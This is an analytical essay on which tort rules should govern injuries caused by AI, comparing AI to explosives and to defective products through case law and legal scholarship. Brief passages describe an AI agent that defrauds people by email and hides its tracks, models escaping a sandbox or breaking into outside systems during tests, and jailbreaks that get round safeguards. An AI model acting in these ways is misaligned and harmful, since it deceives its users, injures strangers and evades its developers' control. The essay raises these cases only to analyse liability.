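# Comparing AI to explosives and defective products: the case for strict liability and safety regulation

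## Negligence, strict liability and product defects

Tort law is the part of private law that lets people who have been harmed make whoever caused the harm pay. Lawyers, legislators and campaigners disagree about which of its rules should govern injuries from artificial intelligence, and they often argue by comparison. Some liken AI to dynamite, and some to a badly designed machine. Some want officials to test and approve it before sale, as they do with medicines. Others see only people doing their work well or badly, and the law already has a rule for that. The choice of comparison matters because each one implies a legal rule, and most of those rules grew out of industrial accidents in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

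Suppose a software company (the "developer" in AI policy) trains a model to steer small delivery carts, and a courier firm (the "deployer") runs a fleet of them. A cart swerves onto the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg.

Her lawyer might argue that the firm is strictly liable for the cart, as a blasting company would be for rock flung from its site. She would then have to prove that the firm ran the carts, that one of them hit her and that her leg broke as a result. CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, a chapter in an open casebook for law students, lists the elements of such a claim as action, causation and harm. How careful the firm was does not matter. The difficulty is that she must first persuade a judge that running delivery carts belongs in the same class as blasting.

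If the woman injured by the cart claims that it was a defective product, she must show that the cart or its software was defective when it left the maker's hands, and that the defect, rather than a pothole or a prankster, sent it off course. If she claims negligence instead, she must identify someone who did less than a reasonable person would have done, such as an engineer who skipped a test or a manager who ignored reports of near misses, and show that this lapse caused her leg injury. Negligence is usually the hardest thing for an outsider to prove, because the evidence is in the companies' own files.

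### What negligence leaves unpaid

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Judges usually explain reasonable care as the care an imaginary reasonable person would take. Some American judges, following Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), have said that a defendant should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent.

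Some invented figures for the courier firm illustrate this. Without an extra check on its sensors, the firm has a 4 per cent chance each year of a serious accident that would do $5 million of harm, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year. The check costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1 per cent, which reduces the expected harm to $50,000. Because the check costs less than the $150,000 of expected harm it avoids, a reasonable firm buys it, and a firm that skips it is negligent. A second precaution, costing $80,000 a year, would halve the remaining chance and avoid only another $25,000 of expected harm, so a firm that declines it is not negligent.

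Even when the firm is careful, its carts cause an average of $50,000 in harm a year. Under negligence, the people the carts hit bear this residual risk. Strict liability holds a defendant liable for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careful, so the firm bears the $50,000 instead.

In this example, strict liability affects the firm's activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity it does, but not how carefully it does it. The firm still buys the check and declines the second precaution, because $25,000 in extra damages is cheaper than $80,000 in prevention. If the carts earn $120,000 a year before safety costs, the firm makes $20,000 under negligence but loses $30,000 under strict liability, so it will probably close the service.

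Closure is a good result only if the $120,000 captures everything the carts are worth. If the town gets benefits that nobody pays the firm for, strict liability could end a service worth keeping. The calculation also holds only if a court can find out which precautions the firm took. If it cannot, a firm under a negligence rule may skip the sensor check and escape liability for that too, in which case strict liability does improve care.

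### From reservoirs to section 20

English judges adopted strict liability for hazards in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a case about a flooded coal mine. The owners of a mill had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through a disused shaft and ran along old passages into a neighbour's mine. Boston recounts in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) that the neighbour's claim fitted none of the existing forms. The mill owners had not been negligent, because they had not known about the old workings. The flooding was too indirect for trespass, and nuisance required something that offended the senses, which a pond did not. Justice Blackburn nevertheless held that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed, but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which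 later English judges took to mean unusual ones.

It is hard to know now why the judges took this step. Oliphant (2014), in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*, thinks it plausible that two dam failures influenced them. One killed 78 people at Holmfirth in 1852, and the other killed at least 238 at Sheffield in 1864. Parliament had already begun to authorise new reservoirs only if the builders accepted a duty to compensate the victims of a breach. *Rylands* gave the neighbours of a private reservoir much the same protection.

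Twelve years later the Court of Appeal applied the idea to a machine. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road had set fire to a haystack. Lord Bramwell thought it just that "if a person uses a dangerous machine, he should pay for the damage". If the machine did not earn enough to cover the damage, he said, it was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". The same reasoning applies to the courier firm that loses $30,000 a year once it has to pay for every broken leg.

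Bramwell's words fit a motor car just as well, and lawyers at first assumed that the same rule would apply. Within thirty years, the Court of Appeal rejected that view in *Wing v London General Omnibus Company*. A motor bus had skidded on a greasy road at about five miles an hour, and a passenger had injured her foot getting out. The judges saw no evidence that motor buses were unmanageable enough to justify the stricter rule, and since then English drivers have, with rare exceptions, been liable only for negligence. Close to 8,000 people a year were dying on British roads by the mid-1960s, Oliphant notes, so a machine can cause many deaths without the law imposing strict liability for it.

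American courts were slow to adopt *Rylands*. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s, and only about half the states had adopted some version of it by the 1930s. Courts accepted strict liability more readily for explosives, a history the Supreme Court of Alaska summarized in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). The leading case is *Exner v. Sherman Power Construction* (1931), in which stored dynamite blew up and injured people who lived about 935 feet away. A federal appeals court held the company liable regardless of fault. It reasoned that the loss should fall on the owner of the dangerous business rather than on a stranger whose only connection with the explosion was being harmed by it.

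The American Law Institute, whose members are judges, practitioners and academics, then turned these decisions into a general rule. The Institute publishes Restatements, which are summaries of US common law that courts often follow but need not. In the first Restatement of Torts (1938) it proposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities. These had to carry a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and they could not be a matter of common usage. In section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) it renamed them "abnormally dangerous" activities and gave judges six factors to weigh:

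- (a) whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property;
- (b) how likely any harm is to be serious;
- (c) whether the risk is one that reasonable care cannot eliminate;
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- (e) whether the place is inappropriate for it;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

An official comment adds that a judge need not find all six, though ordinarily several.

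Courts have disagreed about whether the longer list was an improvement. In *Yukon Equipment*, thieves blew up a magazine that held about 80,000 pounds of explosives outside Anchorage, and the blast damaged buildings two miles away. The Supreme Court of Alaska thought the storage would count as abnormally dangerous under the six factors but refused to use them for explosives. The majority thought that weighing degrees of risk and the suitability of the site seemed to "suggest a negligence standard", and that more than a century of decisions had already established strict liability for explosives.

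Maine's highest court, by contrast, dropped its negligence requirement for blasting cases and adopted the six factors in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*. The court counted at least 41 states with some form of strict liability for blasting. The Dyers still had to prove that the blasting had damaged their home. The contractor had set off more than 100 blasts nearby, and the basement floor had sunk by as much as three inches, but Maine houses also crack with age and damp. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation, which could matter a good deal to someone suing over the output of a complex system.

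Plaintiffs have had little success with the doctrine outside explosives cases. Boston read roughly 100 decisions from the 35 years before 1999 and found that plaintiffs rarely won and that factor (c) was nearly always the reason. Judges tended to ask whether reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, although the Restatement's test is whether it could eliminate the risk. Most courts also described the activity broadly, for example as "placing petroleum in underground tanks", which care can make much safer, rather than as keeping petrol in a leaking tank, which no amount of care can make safe. His survey is a sample and now an old one, but it suggests that anyone who wants AI in the same class as blasting has to argue against most of the case law.

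The Institute shortened the test again in section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010. An activity is now abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved uses reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage. The suitability of the place and the activity's value to the community are no longer separate factors. In the terms of the courier example, the first condition requires a large residual risk. The second helps to explain why driving is not subject to strict liability in America either. Whether AI meets either condition is much disputed.

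### From a wooden wheel to the 1998 Restatement

People injured by manufactured goods used to face a different obstacle. In the 1842 English case *Winterbottom v Wright*, a man hurt by a defective mail coach could not sue the supplier because he was not a party to the contract to provide it. The requirement to be a party to the contract is called privity. A standard textbook quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) credits Judge Benjamin Cardozo with having "substantially abolished" it for negligence cases.

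*MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York, arose when Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed under him because the spokes of a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Judge Cardozo held that a product is "a thing of danger" if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made, and that a manufacturer who knows people other than the buyer will use it without new tests owes those people care in making it. The dissenting judge noted that the wheel company had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of which had previously been found to be made of bad wood. MacPherson won in negligence because a reasonable inspection could have revealed the flaw and nobody had made one.

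A victim with no such evidence was in a weaker position, as the Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) shows. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one burst and cut her hand badly. She could not point to any careless act by the bottler. *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, a later study of the litigation, reports that a jury awarded her $2,900. The court's majority upheld the award under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule of evidence that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily would not happen without it. The bottler had produced evidence of considerable precautions, but the majority left it to the jury to decide whether that evidence was good enough.

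Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that the court should openly impose liability without negligence. If a jury may find negligence however strong the evidence of care, he wrote, the court is in effect already doing so. He reasoned that a manufacturer can foresee some hazards and stop others from recurring, while the public cannot. An injury may ruin the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers. Manufacturing processes are also often secret or hard for outsiders to understand, so the injured person can seldom identify what went wrong or answer the manufacturer's experts.

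Nineteen years later, the whole Supreme Court of California agreed with Traynor in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). A piece of wood had flown out of a home power tool and hit its owner's forehead because the tool's screws were too weak to hold its parts together under normal vibration. Traynor wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in it injures someone. The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries, rather than the injured people, who were "powerless to protect themselves". The American Law Institute soon adopted a similar rule, meant for the whole country, in section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts. It made a seller liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller had taken all possible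 care.

American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a flaw in the glass of one bottle, makes a unit differ from its intended design. A design defect, as in the Shopsmith's screws, is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. A failure to warn occurs when the maker leaves out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Manufacturing defects are easy to identify because a court can compare the broken unit with the maker's own plans. When the alleged defect is in the plans themselves, the court needs another standard, and American courts have used two. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user is entitled to expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a safer alternative design.

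*Garcia v. Halsett*, a 1970 California case that CALI reprints, would probably come out the same way under both the consumer-expectations and risk-utility tests. An 11-year-old boy reached into a launderette washing machine that had stopped, and it started again and twisted his arm. A switch that sold for about $2 would have cut the power when he opened the door. Users surely expect a machine to stay still while its door is open, and the price of the switch is small compared with the risk of such an injury. The tests can diverge when a product is too complicated for ordinary users to have a definite idea of how safe it should be. The case also shows what strict liability adds to negligence. The launderette's owner had neither designed nor installed the machines and had thought them perfectly safe, but the appeal court held that the jury should have been instructed on strict liability.

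Weighing a $2 switch against an injured arm is much like the calculation the courier firm had to make about its sensor check. The American Law Institute more or less accepted this similarity in its 1998 Restatement on products. It kept strict liability for manufacturing defects. For design defects, it required the plaintiff, in most cases, to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks. It also judged warnings by what would have been reasonable. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, calls the new approach to design "more like negligence rather than strict liability". CALI's *Strict Products Liability* describes much of the field as eventually returning to negligence, with manufacturing defects as the main exception.

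Courts in some states have kept the older Restatement, as they are free to do. The Supreme Court of Alaska had refused even to make plaintiffs prove that a product was "unreasonably dangerous", because that would restore a burden of proof that strict liability was supposed to remove. In most states, though, a plaintiff who complains about a design gains less from strict products liability than the name suggests. She still has one advantage over a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence claim, because the argument concerns the product and she need not find out who in the company did what. This matters for AI because every copy of a trained model is the same, so complaints about one will mostly be about its design.

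### How a legal analogy works

*MacPherson* also shows how judges extend a rule from one object to another. Buick's lawyers argued that a manufacturer owed a duty to strangers only for poisons, explosives and deadly weapons, "things whose normal function it is to injure or destroy". The rule had begun with a jar of falsely labelled poison, but New York's judges had since applied it to a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn. Cardozo reasoned that, like the poison, these need not hurt anyone if the maker took care, but would foreseeably hurt someone other than the buyer if the maker did not. He said this was why the duty had existed from the start, and that it applied equally to a car built to travel at fifty miles an hour.

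An argument by analogy has three parts: a known case, a feature the new thing shares with it, and the reason that feature justified the rule. People often leave out the reason, though the argument depends mostly on it. Many things resemble dynamite in some respect, but a resemblance supports strict liability only if the shared feature is the one that led courts to impose strict liability for dynamite.

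Two people can agree that two things share a feature and still disagree about why that feature justifies liability. A traction engine and a motor bus are both heavy, powered vehicles on a public road. On Bramwell's reasoning, that whoever profits from a dangerous machine should pay for its damage, the bus company should have paid. The judges in *Wing* looked for exceptional danger, did not find it, and did not hold the company liable.

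In *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. He describes how litigation over new technology turns into "battles of analogies". Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the systems collage tools, while critics of that description compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The choice of analogy also affects regulation. Maas warns that calling AI a product implies that it fits easily into product-safety law, which may not address risks that arise while a developer is still building the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that three common pictures of AI are each partly right but hide something: a tool under product liability, infrastructure under safety regulation and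 an intermediary under platform rules.

Maas holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for public debate, where people use metaphors for different purposes. There is less freedom when an analogy is used to make somebody pay for an injury, because the old rule already had a purpose and we can check whether applying it to the new case serves that purpose. A lawyer who compares the courier's carts to dynamite has to show that the carts remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes care, and that few people run them. A lawyer who compares them to Gladys Escola's bottle has to show that the pedestrian cannot examine the software, and that its maker can insure against the injury and spread the cost.

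## The comparison with explosives

A blasting company pays for the damage its flying rock does even if it laid every charge correctly. Several American law professors think that companies that build frontier models, the most capable current AI systems, should be liable in the same way. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, likens building these systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He accepts that applying the rule to software would extend the law considerably, but he thinks the reasons for the rule already apply to software.

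### Who would pay, and for which systems

Weil would make the developer pay. He considers it abnormally dangerous to create powerful systems that nobody, including their builders, understands well. He also helped to design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) illustrates it with a user who tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way is to trick people by email and steal their identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. Under the bill, a victim would have to prove that a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable. Some torts depend on what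 the wrongdoer was thinking, so the bill lets a court draw the same inference from the system's conduct as it would from a person's, unless the developer can rebut it.

The bill makes developers strictly liable, but its rule is narrower than the one for blasting. A blaster must pay for a broken roof even if nobody did anything wrong, whereas a developer is liable under the bill only if the AI system does something that would be wrongful if a person did it.

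Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, looks at particular uses of AI instead of the most capable models. She applies the six factors of section 520 to a widely used tool that analyses patients' data to decide who should get extra care, and that favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that the tool arguably qualifies as abnormally dangerous. For AI in general, she would drop two of the factors, common usage and the inappropriateness of the place, and would consider that the creators do not know precisely how their systems reach conclusions. Her rule would cover only injuries to people, land and personal property, and AI companies would pay through compulsory insurance modelled on the scheme for nuclear plants. But an unfair ranking of patients is very different from rock thrown by a blast, and a court that found this tool abnormally dangerous would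 find it hard to say which medical software is not.

Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), written soon after OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems during tests, focuses mainly on language models that can hack. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would be liable as the host, but apparently not if someone downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and used it on another firm's machines. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even then. Porcaro admits that courts might be reluctant to accept his proposal because they have usually applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, while hackers mostly cause financial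 loss and steal data.

Deven Desai applies *Rylands* to AI in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026). If a company builds software meant to stay in a sandbox, an area isolated from the rest of a computer or network, and then loses control of it, Desai thinks a lawyer could sue the company under Justice Blackburn's rule about things likely to do mischief if they escape. In his view, the requirement that the activity be uncommon would be easier to meet here because most people have no access to such systems. When a product hurts its user, he points to products liability instead.

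Desai's version is the closest to the old cases, because it involves something dangerous that its owner meant to contain and that harms a stranger when it escapes. It is also narrow, because it would not help people harmed by a model after its developer deliberately put it on sale, who are among the people Weil most wants to protect.

### Risk that care does not remove

All four writers rely on the claim that AI can remain seriously dangerous even when its makers are careful. Porcaro compares AI to blasting a tunnel, where some debris may always land somewhere unexpected. He argues that a language model's safeguards are bound to be imperfect because the system is complex, does not always respond the same way and accepts whatever a user types.

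Weil gives the example of a developer that does all the standard training, testing and evaluation before releasing a model. Someone then "jailbreaks" it, which means getting round its safeguards with cleverly written requests, and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

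There is some evidence that safeguards fail in this way. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the best-protected ones took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break. This supports the claim that care cannot eliminate the risk, but it does not show how much physical harm remains likely, which matters as much under the American Law Institute's current test.

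### Sparing courts the engineering

In a negligence case, judges and juries may have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what a reasonable AI company would have done. Porcaro sees avoiding this as an advantage of strict liability. Blasting is a mature trade, so a court can consult its standards to decide whether a blaster was careful, but the people who train frontier models are still working out what their standards should be.

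In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about a proposed safety law, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called best practices in AI safety "the subject of original scientific research". But it still proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of those practices and this had materially contributed to the harm. Weil objected that a company could follow every known practice and still release a model that helped someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible course might be to wait until the practices improve. If the company has to pay for the harm even when it followed them, he argues, its own engineers have a reason to assess whether the known safeguards are good enough, which they can judge better than a regulator can.

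Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who defends negligence as the main rule for AI, thinks such worries about courts are probably overblown for self-driving cars and other single-purpose systems. In lawsuits over ordinary cars, judges look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the model and the number of people who died in it. Judges don't need to trace a calculation through the software, any more than they need neuroscience to decide whether a human driver was careless.

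That is a good answer for the courier's carts, which build up an accident record as they run. A new frontier model has no such record at release, so a jury would have less evidence to consider. Even under strict liability, the court would still need some engineering evidence, because a judge would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough for the rule to apply and whether one of them caused the injury.

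### Who should bear the loss

Supporters of strict liability for AI often repeat Lord Bramwell's argument that whoever profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it causes. Henson objects to letting AI companies profit while other people bear the cost of injuries. Weil adds that developers can raise their prices so that customers share the cost of accidents. On its own, this argument is too broad, since it would also have made the bus company in *Wing* pay.

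To distinguish such cases, the American legal theorist George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should be able to recover for harm from a risk that is greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. Two motorists endanger each other to about the same degree, so neither should recover for an accident unless the other drove badly. A pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so the pilot should pay if the plane falls on them. The Sherman company's dynamite put the people living 935 feet away in much the same position as the people on the ground.

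If an AI agent escapes from a developer's tests and damages a hospital's computers, Fletcher's principle supports the hospital's claim because the hospital did not expose the developer to a similar danger. Weil makes the related economic point that a company has some reason to be careful when customers unhappy with its AI system can take their business elsewhere, but a stranger such as the hospital has no business to withdraw.

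The principle gives weaker support to a strict liability claim by someone hurt by a chatbot she chose to use, because she was getting something in return for the risk. In future, it may also give weaker support to claims by strangers. If most firms come to run agents that could damage one another's systems, they will be more like motorists, each exposing the others to a similar danger. Running an agent would probably also be a matter of common usage by then.

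Cristina Tilley's *Just Strict Liability* describes a different unfairness. Scholars who think tort law exists to put wrongs right have had trouble explaining strict liability, because it makes people pay even when they acted reasonably. Tilley argues that the wrong lies in delegating care to an instrument that cannot perceive, understand a situation or act as a human would. Someone who does this has knowingly given up the ability to give real care, and should pay for the resulting harm even if the decision was reasonable. She applies the argument to autonomous vehicles, robot journalists and facial recognition.

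In the courier example, the firm replaced riders, who might have noticed the pedestrian and felt some concern for her, with carts that cannot feel concern. Because the firm delegated the work, Tilley's reasoning seems to make the deployer liable before the developer, the reverse of Weil's proposal. Tilley's argument is strongest for crude machines. Once a cart notices pedestrians more reliably than a tired rider does, it is harder to say that the firm gave up on care by using it. This kind of progress weakens Weil's argument less, because a more capable system can also do more damage when it goes wrong.

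### The decision to release

Suppose a developer expects to earn $30 million from a new model after all costs, including safety. The developer has taken every precaution worth its cost, but the model's expected harm to strangers is still $50 million, mostly because of a small chance of a very large accident.

If a negligence case considers only whether the developer took those precautions, the developer will not have to pay. It releases the model and keeps the $30 million while strangers bear the $50 million, for a net loss of $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the $50 million itself, so it does not release the model because doing so would lose it $20 million. This is the same activity-level argument as in the courier example, where strict liability led the service to close. It again assumes that the earnings reflect all the model's benefits, which Ramakrishnan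 thinks would seldom be true.

Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree mainly about whether negligence really lets the release go ahead. Their argument dates from 2024, when Ramakrishnan and two co-authors suggested that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be the main way to govern AI, because it directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI.

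Weil's case depends on courts usually asking narrow questions in negligence trials. If he ran someone over in his SUV, Weil writes, a court would ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects judges to similarly ask whether AI companies used established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built the system at all. In his unpublished *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026), which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil goes further. He argues that some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent, and that in those cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

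Ramakrishnan replies that not releasing the model is a precaution. Learned Hand's comparison applies to it. Holding the model back costs the developer $30 million and avoids $50 million of harm, so a reasonable developer would hold it back, and one that releases it is negligent.

Courts have sometimes reasoned this way. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground lost her claim because the risk was very small. But Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket there at all if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

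Ramakrishnan accepts that judges throw out some claims of this kind. Few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier road to the grocery store, although the extra miles put pedestrians at risk. He thinks this is because society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving. He argues that society does not similarly tolerate a company that justifies releasing a potentially dangerous AI system by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented what it might do. A developer that offered this defence would invite punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish.

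He looked for an AI developer that had tried it and found none. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps to make it safe.

Ramakrishnan seems to be right about what negligence means, because nothing in the idea of reasonable care prevents a jury from asking whether a company should have released a product. Weil's claim is better read as a prediction about what courts will do, which is harder to dismiss. *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, while the model in the example presumably has many satisfied customers. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case was about testing and safeguards, which is what Weil expects the argument to be about.

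Uncertainty about how courts will rule also affects the developer's decision. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a court would call the release itself negligent. It then expects to pay $25 million in damages, which leaves $5 million of profit, so it releases the model. It would hold back only if it put the chance above 60 per cent, or somewhat lower if it feared punitive damages. Under strict liability, the developer doesn't face this uncertainty, provided it expects victims to prove that the model harmed them.

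### Connecting the lapse to the injury

Proving that a careless act caused an injury can be hard. If an engineer at the courier firm skipped a test, the pedestrian has to show that the test would probably have revealed the fault, and that the firm would then have repaired the carts or kept them off the pavement.

Weil argues that victims of AI will often be unable to do this. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that gives someone physically harmful advice after its developer failed to test it enough. The model's workings are so opaque that nobody can trace the advice to the missing test. Under current law, the victims of the email fraud in Weil's example would have to name a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, and they may be unable to identify one. Strict liability removes this requirement, because the plaintiff only has to connect her injury to the model.

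Ramakrishnan answers that courts already require less proof of causation when the usual rules would defeat too many deserving plaintiffs. For example, someone injured by a product with no warning label will find it hard to prove that she would have read and obeyed one. Many American courts therefore apply a "heeding presumption", which lets her case go to the jury on fairly weak evidence that she would have.

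*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) went further. Doctors at a naval hospital had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her lawyers had to show that the excess dose caused the disease, since prescribing a normal dose would not have been negligent. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

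Ramakrishnan also cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard. The crew had last seen the man more than five hours before they noticed he was missing, so a search might well have failed. The appeal court still ordered the defendant to pay full damages. Jurors usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, and Ramakrishnan thinks a plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness can expect some leniency about causation.

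His examples answer Weil well when a developer has clearly skipped a precaution. The pedestrian could rely on *Zuchowicz* if the missing test was meant to catch sudden swerves. The examples are less help to someone injured by a model whose developer did all the usual tests, because she can't point to a lapse that would justify relaxing the proof of causation. She would have to argue that releasing the model was itself negligent. If a court agreed, the causal problem would largely disappear, since the model could not have hurt her if it had never been released. Much of this dispute therefore depends on the earlier one about whether courts will judge the decision to release.

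Even under strict liability, victims may be unable to show that a particular model was involved. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what people do with it. If it publishes the weights instead, a criminal can use a copy in private, and the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model he used. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore be tempted to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Ramakrishnan points out that this temptation exists under both strict liability and negligence, but that under negligence a company that published the weights without a good reason would be more likely to be found careless.

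## The comparison with defective machines

A blasting company pays for damage even when its dynamite worked as intended, but a toolmaker pays only if the tool was defective. People who compare AI with a faulty machine want developers to be liable on the same terms as toolmakers. This approach is less demanding of developers than Weil's rule, because the victim has to prove a defect. But it applies to many more systems, because product law covers ordinary products as well as exceptionally dangerous ones. It would probably cover the courier's carts whether or not they resemble blasting.

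### Why the maker should pay

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is the main academic defender of this approach. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) describes product law as a series of responses to new technology. The car led judges to abandon the privity rule, and mass production led them to adopt strict liability. She thinks product law can now adapt to AI.

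Like Traynor, she points to what the maker knows and to its ability to spread losses among its customers. She adds that the maker can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 200 courier firms each run 100 carts, all using the same steering model, and the model sometimes misclassifies wet paving as road. Each firm could discover the fault with $30,000 of tests, or $6 million in all. The developer could find it once, for $400,000, and send everyone a corrected model. If the fault survives and the carts do $2 million of harm a year, the developer can recover the money by charging an extra $100 a year for each of the 20,000 carts, while an injured pedestrian has no customers to share the loss.

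Lawyers call the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Sharkey suggests that courts should look for that party instead of arguing whether software is a product or a service. Her example is *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian blamed the design of Lyft's app, which required drivers to take their eyes off the road to answer its queries. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk.

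The developer will not always be the cheapest cost avoider. If one courier firm sends its carts past a school gate at closing time, it can prevent an accident there more cheaply than the developer can.

A more serious difficulty is that judges first adopted strict liability for products when most cases were about manufacturing defects, like the flaw in Gladys Escola's bottle. Sharkey partly acknowledges this when she writes that the reasons for strict liability were comparatively weak for designs and warnings. Most complaints about AI will be about design, so her argument can't rely on Traynor's alone.

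She relies instead on how lawsuits change a company's incentives and, above all, on the information they produce. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trials before a medicine goes on sale, but some dangers appear only when many more, and more varied, people take it. The US Supreme Court has noted that the agency has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers know more about them. The threat of a lawsuit gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking for harm after the sale. The agency then receives their findings and can tighten its requirements.

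Sharkey thinks liability could produce information about AI while regulators are still learning what to require. Product law can impose duties to test and warn after a sale, so a developer that tested its model before release could not then ignore what happens once people start using it. This seems a good argument for having some liability, though a negligence rule would also produce much of the same information. The particular advantage of product law is that the trial is about the model itself, so the developer has to explain the model's behavior as well as its employees' conduct.

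Sharkey also wants liability to extend to companies further up the supply chain. Many AI services are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. California's Supreme Court has held that suppliers of components can be strictly liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and Sharkey would treat a foundation model as a component. A developer that disclaimed responsibility for what other companies built with its model might still be liable for supplying a defective component.

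Sharkey goes further, citing *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which a company sold bare-metal turbines and another manufacturer added gaskets containing asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn the workers. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might also have to act if it learns that people are retraining its system to produce sexual images of children. But the turbines needed the dangerous part to work, whereas an image generator works without anyone abusing it, so *DeVries* supports her less here than it does for ordinary components.

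### Training as design

A court that examines a machine's design looks at its parts and how they fit together. A trained model has no physical parts, but a court can examine the choices its developer made. Suppose the cart hit the pedestrian because its steering model was trained on very little footage of wet cobblestones. Her expert witness could criticize the selection of training data, the absence of a wet-weather test and the lack of a safeguard that stops the cart when its sensors give conflicting readings. For each choice, the expert could propose an alternative and estimate its cost.

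The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would write this idea into law. It defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer therefore could not escape a design claim just by saying that nobody intended the model's behavior.

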